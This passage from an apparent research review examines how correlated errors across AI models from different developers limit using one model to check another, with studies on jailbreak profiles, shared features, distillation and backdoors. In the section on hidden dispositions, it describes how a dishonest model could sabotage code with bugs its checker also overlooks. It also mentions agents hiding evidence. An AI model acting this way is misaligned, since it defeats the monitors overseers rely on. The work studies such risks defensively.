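A bigger problem is that the outcome is part of every forecaster's error. When an unlikely event happens, everyone who thought it unlikely is wrong in the same direction. Suppose two programs pick every forecast at random between 0 and 1, independently of each other, and half the answers turn out to be yes. The correlation of their errors is

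variance of outcome / (variance of outcome + variance of forecast) = (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75.

Correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 are therefore weak evidence that the three models reason alike. A better test would be to compare the forecasts separately for questions that resolved yes and questions that resolved no. All three models in Spiro's data overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a clearer sign of a shared fault.

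*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found more variety. Models given the same market data and news generally made quite different forecasts. Two Llama 4 models from Meta were among the pairs that differed most. Forecasts can differ and still be wrong in the same direction, so this doesn't rule out correlated errors.

### Evidence for a middle position

*Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025) provides the main evidence against a strict monoculture. It tested 50 models on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt, including open models with 1 billion to 141 billion parameters and leading commercial ones. The models rarely all rejected the same person, whereas if they were nearly interchangeable, most people rejected by one would also be rejected by the rest. The models were still clearly similar, and the paper concludes that neither monoculture nor wide variety describes them well.

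This supports the hope that at least one of many models won't share a given fault. It is less reassuring for a company that adds a single checker, which gives it one chance to find such a model rather than 50. Changing the prompt produced some variety even within one model. That may help with ordinary mistakes, but the model has the same hidden dispositions whichever prompt it is given.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports the opposite of the usual pattern, in which more accurate models fail in more similar ways. Across 62 tasks, the deviations of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, were almost uncorrelated (0.12), while the weaker models' deviations had an average correlation of 0.90. The comparison includes only one pair of strong models, so it supports little more than expecting some exceptions to the usual pattern.

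### Hard questions and tempting answers

Two models with nothing in common can still fail on the same questions more often than their overall accuracy would suggest, because some questions are harder for both. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy, with a 5% chance of error for each model, half are hard, with a 45% chance, and the two models' errors on any given question are independent. Each model is wrong on 25% of the test, so multiplying their overall error rates gives 6.25% as the share of questions both get wrong. The actual share is 10.25%, and the correlation between their errors is 0.21.

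Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others. If forgetting a minus sign leads to option B, two people who separately forget it will both choose B. The baselines used by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues treat all wrong options as equally attractive, a limitation that Kim and colleagues acknowledge. In a separate check on difficulty, Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions.

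Other studies have tried to account for some wrong answers being more tempting than others when calculating how often models should agree by chance. Tieman and Markou estimated how tempting each answer was from the other models' wrong answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) adjusted for each model's habits, such as a preference for options in a certain position. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same wrong answer on 6 of the 12 science questions that both missed (50%), compared with an expected 27%. That difference could easily be due to luck, but the excess was statistically significant for two smaller Claude models.

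Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, added difficulty to the baseline for both leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. Their model, borrowed from educational testing, is

P(model j answers item i correctly) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ),

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the sum into a probability. The items were individual answer options, so the baseline could also allow for tempting wrong answers. Much of the apparent dependence disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

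This doesn't prove that the models are independent, because the baseline learns which questions are hard from the models' own answers. If every model had learned the same myth, a question about it would count as hard. Tieman and Markou's correction has the same weakness. Jo and colleagues showed the problem by fitting the baseline to OpenAI's models alone. Almost no correlation remained, though these models presumably have a lot in common. It reappeared as they added other companies' models to the comparison. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They conclude that there is some real dependence on Hugging Face, where models grouped by their origins, but can't tell whether there is any on Helm.

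A measure of difficulty that comes from people avoids this circularity. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label the logical relation between two sentences for 1,000 pairs. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and how much they disagreed gave a measure of its difficulty. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Shuffling each model's errors among pairs of similar difficulty reduced it to 0.06, so difficulty for humans explained only a small part of the correlation. For k judges with an average correlation r, the equivalent number of independent votes is

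k/(1 + (k − 1)r) = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. However, about half of the wrong labels on those pairs were "contradiction", a word the models may use more broadly than the human labellers did. This method can't distinguish a shared convention from a shared mistake.

### Current models

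In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges. Each judge chose the better of two responses, and a choice that disagreed with the reference label counted as an error. The table compares these three models with three Gemini models and with five small, older models from five developers, on two sets of response pairs.

| Judges | RewardBench: accuracy | RewardBench: error correlation | PKU-SafeRLHF: accuracy | PKU-SafeRLHF: error correlation |
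|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small models | 66% | 0.20 | 65% | 0.29 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 65% | 0.32 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 71% | 0.60 |

On RewardBench, GPT, Claude and Grok erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Among the six stronger models, errors by two models from different developers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as for two Gemini models (0.40), so using another leading developer's model added essentially no independence on this benchmark. The correlation between a strong model and a small one was only 0.07, but the small models were much less accurate. Adding them to the six strong judges raised majority-vote accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok achieved as a group of three.

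Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty using the small models' errors, and the correlation between the strong models barely changed. This check is limited because a question that a small model gets wrong may be trivial for Claude Opus 5.

Wrong labels could matter more. Suppose 3% of the reference labels are wrong and two models each make independent mistakes on 5% of questions. On the mislabelled questions, both models will usually answer correctly and be marked wrong. Their measured accuracy would be about 92% and their measured error correlation about 0.33, even though their real mistakes are independent. Hossain and colleagues report that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation among their weaker judges, but those judges made so many real errors that a few false ones would make little difference. For the strongest models, someone should recheck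 the questions they all miss before treating 0.56 as a measure of shared mistakes.

### What correlation means for a checker

A company choosing a checker needs to know how often both models will accept something false. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is r, that happens at a rate of

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If both models are wrong 20% of the time and the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.3, both accept a false claim 8.8% of the time. A checker with the same error rate but a correlation of 0.2 lowers this to 7.2%. A checker with half the error rate and the original correlation lowers it from 8.8% to 5.6%.

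In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied 15 models from five families, training simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a company would gain much more from testing particular pairs than from requiring that the two models come from different families.

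Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often three or more models all fail together. Three models could each be wrong on half the questions, with no correlation between any two, and all be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, therefore counted how often all 67 models in a set from 21 providers failed on the same question. The set included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while the best estimate from the pairwise correlations was 2.3%. Errors in the answer key or the automatic marking could account for some of the 17.

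The question format also made a large difference. Every multiple-choice science question was answered correctly by at least one model, perhaps because with so many models, one usually guesses right. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions and had the models write their own answers, all the models missed the same 10 (12.7%). Code review and other oversight work rarely involve a list of options, so multiple-choice results may make a large panel look safer than it is.

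### From wrong answers to hidden dispositions

None of these studies tested for a planted trigger or a shared goal, and a high error correlation isn't evidence of either. A wrong answer usually means that a model lacks some knowledge or skill, while a hidden disposition concerns what a model does with the skills it has. Two models could miss all the same chemistry questions or different ones, whether they share a backdoor or only one of them has it.

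Several Claude models usually failed the false-grading test described earlier, while other companies' models usually passed. Yet leading models from different companies, including Claude, make many of the same errors when used as ordinary judges. A company that looked only at those shared errors would have underestimated how much a second developer's model could help in the false-grading test.

Shared errors still matter for hidden dispositions in two ways. They show that separate development doesn't, in general, make models independent, so anyone who claims that two models' hidden faults are independent needs evidence about those faults. They can also help a dishonest model escape detection by an honest one. If both models tend to overlook the same subtle kind of bug, the dishonest one could sabotage code with a bug of that kind, and the honest one would approve the code without colluding.

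Researchers could come closer to measuring the risk by having models review one another's actual misconduct. They could collect cases in which one developer's agent hid evidence or sabotaged code, remove signs of which model was responsible, and ask other developers' models to look for problems. If a reviewer more often misses the kinds of misconduct it tends to commit itself than equally subtle kinds it rarely commits, shared dispositions are probably making the review less effective. The transcripts that Lynch and colleagues published would be a good starting point.

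Researchers could also measure how often each model misbehaves in each of several hundred scenarios and see whether the rates rise and fall together. They would have to compare scenarios that put similar pressure on the model, because an extreme scenario can make every model misbehave, just as a hard question can make every model answer wrongly. Neither test would find a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows. The closest available measurement for such backdoors is still the experiment across several training recipes described earlier.

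## How much of the likeness comes from the data

Models from different developers make many of the same errors, but this doesn't show that their shared training text causes them. To measure the effect of the text, researchers need to compare models that share it with models that don't, holding everything else equal. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for one kind of failure, complying with a harmful request, in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*.

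### The same data in a new run

Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a public set of small models that covers 25 data recipes. For each recipe it has three models with 1 billion parameters, each pretrained separately on 100 billion tokens. The three differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the text. Chang and colleagues put each of the 75 base models through the same post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples, producing 150 models. The post-training included examples of refusing harmful requests.

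They then collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and used another model to judge which responses were refusals. This gave each model a profile, the share of responses to each prompt that were not refusals. To compare two models, they correlated the profiles across all the prompts. Because 20 responses give only a rough estimate, even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. Chang and colleagues corrected for this with

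corrected correlation = r / √(ρ₁ρ₂),

where r is the raw correlation and ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how reliable each profile is, judging by how well half of a model's responses predict the other half.

The table shows the average correlation for three kinds of model pair. The third column gives the chance that a prompt that breaks one model at least nine times in ten also breaks the other at least that often. The last column shows how often two attacks ranked in the opposite order on the second model when one had beaten the other by 10 to 20 percentage points on the first.

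| What the two models share | Correlation | Prompt reliably breaks both | Order of two attacks reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data recipe | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

A new pretraining run on the same data lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowers it by only another 0.032. For all 25 recipes, the correlation was highest between models that shared a run, lower between models that shared only a recipe, and lowest between models that shared neither. Chang and colleagues also compared 91 attack templates, standard wrappers for any harmful request. The same template worked best on both models in 67% of pairs that shared a run and in 27% of pairs that shared only a recipe.

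Reusing the seed makes pretraining runs only slightly more alike. Chang and colleagues repeated one run twice with its original seed, so the starting weights and the order of the text were identical. Rounding differences of the kind that Donaghy and colleagues eliminated still made training diverge. The repeats' final weights were about 94% as far from the original run's as those of a run with a different seed. The jailbreak profiles of the three runs correlated at 0.844, much closer to the figure for a new seed than to the figure for a shared run.

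Chance in training affects which prompts a model fails on more than the data does, so sharing data does not make two models fail on the same prompts. Developers who pretrain their own models always have separate runs, so their models show the larger of the two drops in correlation even if their corpora are identical. Chance may also affect whether data poisoning works. In the experiment with command-line agents, one backdoor's success rate varied widely between models that differed only in their seed.

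However, changing the data makes models only slightly more different, and the models in every kind of pair remain much alike. Based on the squared correlations, one model's profile would account for about 66% of the variation in another's if the two share a recipe, and about 61% if they don't.

Data matters more for how often a model can be jailbroken than for which prompts jailbreak it. The data recipe accounts for 49% of the variance between models in their overall jailbreak rate, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the post-training examples for 19%. The 49% figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 12% to 70%. Two developers who choose the same weak corpus might therefore both produce models that are easy to jailbreak, though often with different prompts. The differences between recipes were small, however, with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points in their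 average rates. Comparing a single model from each of two recipes put the recipes in the wrong order 23.4% of the time.

### What the experiment leaves open

Most of the likeness also appears in pairs that share neither a run nor a recipe, and the experiment can't show where it comes from. All 150 models had the same architecture and the same post-training examples. The recipes also overlap, since they are mostly English web text and several filter or mix the same corpora differently. The 0.032 is the difference between training on the same text and training on similar text. It is best read as a lower limit on the effect of data, because models trained on unrelated text might agree much less.

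Some of the agreement comes from the prompts. Of the jailbreak prompts, 1,212 combine one of 300 harmful requests with one of the 91 templates. For each model, Chang and colleagues estimated how well each template works and how hard each request is to refuse, and subtracted both effects. On these prompts, the subtraction widened the correlation gap between pairs that share a run and pairs that share only a recipe from 0.210 to 0.525. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the remaining correlation between separate runs was at most about 0.48, so much of their agreement was about which templates and requests work in general. Common web text could still explain part of that agreement, because the subtraction removes a template's strength whatever caused it.

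The automatic judge missed many refusals, and a check against human labels lowered the average non-refusal rate from 53% to 28%. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand, and still found that models from the same run agreed more (a gap of 0.156, interval 0.036 to 0.294). For one recipe, replacing the safety examples with other public ones left the gap almost unchanged.

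These results are harder to extend to large models. The gap was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion, and that range of sizes is too narrow to show a trend. Rival developers also use different examples and rewards in post-training, which could make their models differ more than any pair in this experiment.

The experiment tested jailbreaks, which is its biggest limit as evidence about hidden dispositions. The odd wording that gets past a model's refusals could easily depend on accidents of training. Those accidents may matter much less for a habit learned from thousands of web pages, such as storing passwords insecurely. A hidden objective could resemble either case, and the experiment doesn't show which.

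### The same features in four models

Researchers can also look for likeness inside the models. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each ideally responding to one thing, such as the word "free" or a favourable judgement. Researchers normally train a separate autoencoder for each model. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single one for four small base models: Alibaba's Qwen3, Meta's Llama 3.2, Google's Gemma 3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2. The shared autoencoder captured 96.6% as much of the variation in the models' activity as separate ones did.

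The four models mostly used the features in the same way. On the same piece of text, an average of 59 of each model's 128 most active features were shared by all four models. In a blind test of 90 features, descriptions based on each model's activity alone agreed across all four models for 88 features.

Ognev and colleagues obtained these results on FineWeb-Edu, the text they had used to train the tool, so the likeness might have been specific to that text. When they repeated the measurements on Wikipedia, the median correlation between two models' activity on the same feature was 0.72, compared with 0.79 on FineWeb-Edu. They conclude that the sharing is "a property of the models, not of the shared training text".

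The "training text" in this conclusion is the text used to train the tool, not the four models. All four models probably learned from many of the same web pages, including Wikipedia, so shared pretraining data could explain why they have the same features. They may also have the same features because every model has to learn the same language about the same world.

Researchers could test how much of the likeness comes from the data by adding a model pretrained on very different text, such as the openly licensed corpus that Langlais and colleagues built, and checking whether the features fit it as well as they fit the other models. The method allows new models to be added, since Ognev and colleagues connected Tencent's Hunyuan-1.8B to the finished set of features, which fitted it about as well as a tool made only for that model.

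Some of the sharing comes from the method, because training pushed the tool towards features that worked for all four models. Even if the features do come from common data, they don't guarantee common behaviour. When Ognev and colleagues strengthened the same feature in two models and listed the 30 words it made most likely in each, the median overlap was 19%, compared with zero for mismatched features. Two models can have the same concept and use it differently, which fits the finding that models can learn from the same text and fail on different prompts.

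### Learning from another developer's model

Models from different developers may also be alike because some were trained on the outputs of others, a practice called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found organisations using increasingly sophisticated ways to train on American models' output (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

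The practice also occurs openly and outside China. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* that the Allen Institute fine-tuned OLMo 2 on responses from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Chang and colleagues used OLMo 2's post-training data, so all 150 of their models had probably learned from GPT-4o too. This may be another source of the likeness between models with different recipes.

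Distillation leaves lasting marks on a model's style. Jang and colleagues used grammatical patterns in models' responses, such as which parts of speech follow one another, to identify the models' teachers. They tested 12 public models that other groups had developed from two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The method identified R1 as the teacher of all 12, although most had since gone through reinforcement learning or similar training without any more of R1's responses. However, a model can copy another's phrasing without copying its faults.

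The effect on what models write is moderate. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) measured how similar students' answers were in meaning to the teacher's. Distillation raised the similarity from 0.788 to 0.862 for a Qwen model and from 0.814 to 0.874 for a Llama model, which closed about a third of the remaining gap for each. The high starting figures are hard to interpret because any two sensible answers to the same question will be similar in meaning.

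In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at actions instead. They gave 18 models from eight developers customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Every successful agent has to use certain tools, so they counted only the tools that some successful models used and others didn't. The table shows how often each model's choices matched those of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

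| Model | Same choice as Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Moonshot, Kimi-K2 (with reasoning) | 82.6% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.1 | 81.0% |
| Zhipu, GLM-4.6 | 80.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.3% |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | 75.9% |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | 71.9% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 71.3% |

Moonshot's Kimi-K2 matched Sonnet more often than Anthropic's own Opus 4.1 did, which fits the accusation against Moonshot. But similarity alone can't prove that one model learned from another, and the scores fall in a narrow range. Zhipu's GLM-4.6 scored nearly as high as Kimi-K2, although Anthropic's statement did not name Zhipu.

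Yang and colleagues also distilled a model themselves, and its tool use became more like its teacher's and less like another model's. Distillation may therefore create clusters of similar models instead of making all models alike. A company that pairs Claude with a model distilled from Claude would lose some independence between the two, while a company that pairs models from different clusters might gain some.

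Some developers share base models as well as outputs. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. Two such products can come from a single pretraining run, the case in which Chang and colleagues found by far the greatest likeness. Different post-training would presumably bring the correlation below 0.984, but two products with the same base model still shouldn't count as two separately trained models.

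### AI-written text on the web

A developer can also train its model on text from other developers' models without meaning to, because people publish AI-written text on the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for the detectors' errors. They estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025.

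The amount of AI-written text that reaches a model could be quite different from 24%. A page counts towards that figure even if a person wrote most of it and AI only edited some. The share of such pages was 11.6% on the most central sites, those that other well-connected sites link to, and 27.5% on the least central. A curation pipeline weighted towards well-known sites would probably include less AI-written text than one that takes pages at random.

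AI-written text appeared on the web too late to be the main explanation for likeness among older models. The growth rates that Visokay and colleagues report imply that its share was about 6% at the end of 2023, when the training data for Llama 3.1 ends. It could matter a good deal more for models trained in 2026. They measured the amount of this text but not its effect on models. Unlike the other rival explanations, this one overlaps with shared data, because AI-written pages are part of the web text that developers have in common. If developers filtered those pages out, they would still be training on the same human-written pages.

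### Post-training data, methods and architectures

Many public post-training datasets descend from the same few sources. *OpenDataArena* (2025) reports that most new open datasets rework existing ones or collect answers from stronger models, and that data made from scratch is scarce. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) describes a dense network of datasets whose connections are largely undocumented. It also finds that 19 datasets contain leaked benchmark material, some of it from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that Tieman and Markou used to measure shared errors. Models trained on leaked answers would agree more on that test, including on any mistakes in the answer key. Shared sources probably matter most for smaller and open developers, since the leading companies make much of their own post-training data.

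Post-training data may mainly bring out likeness that is already there. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none about the five test topics. For most of those topics, the model still had one image it used most often, such as a river for time. Adding one example with the most common image raised that image's share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. Adding one with an implausible image, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect.

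Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify such preferences but not introduce them. Their results support a slightly weaker claim, because five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor were enough to teach it. Still, the experiment suggests that pretraining supplies many of the answers a model settles on, though it doesn't tie them to particular text. In a preliminary check, how often an image appeared in pretraining text did not by itself predict whether the model would favour it.

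There is less evidence on architecture. In the regression by Kim and colleagues, sharing an architecture and sharing a company each added a few points of agreement on wrong answers, but the regression did not include pretraining data, so part of either effect could come from shared text. The characteristics the regression did include explained 34% of the variation in agreement on one leaderboard and 61% on the other.

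*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) trained models with three different architectures on the same text in the same order, and found that they went through consistent phases of behaviour. Changing the architecture may therefore make little difference, at least early in the training of models with under 200 million parameters.

### Separating the causes

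All of these causes act at once in commercial models, and outsiders can't separate them by comparing outputs. An experiment could vary them one at a time. Researchers would pretrain small models on two corpora with little in common, for example web pages from before 2022 and the English part of the corpus that Langlais and colleagues built. They would train on each corpus with and without a quarter of the text replaced by AI-written pages, and with two architectures. Three runs of each of the eight combinations would make 24 base models. Researchers would then post-train three copies of each base model, one on examples written by people, one on answers from one developer's model, and one on answers from another developer's model.

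The effect of each cause would be

effect = (average correlation of pairs that share only that cause) − (average correlation of pairs that share none).

Chang and colleagues needed about 745 chip-hours to pretrain a model with 1 billion parameters and about 30 to post-train it. The 24 pretraining runs and 72 rounds of post-training would therefore take about 20,000 chip-hours, less than twice what their study used.

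The most informative pairs would have no corpus, AI-written pages, source of post-training answers or architecture in common. If their jailbreak profiles still correlated at nearly 0.78, most of the likeness would come from the prompts themselves or from what any language model has to learn, and switching developers could not remove it. If the correlation fell to, say, 0.4, the other pairs would show which shared cause raises it again.

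The same 72 models should be tested on more than jailbreaks. They could also answer exam questions and the multiple-choice questions about AI conduct that Tice and colleagues wrote, since the data may account for a different share of the likeness on each test. Shared text might have little effect on which jailbreaks work but a large effect on which myths a model repeats. Adding the same harmless backdoor to every corpus would extend the comparison to planted dispositions, for which no one has yet measured the effects of a new run and a new recipe side by side.
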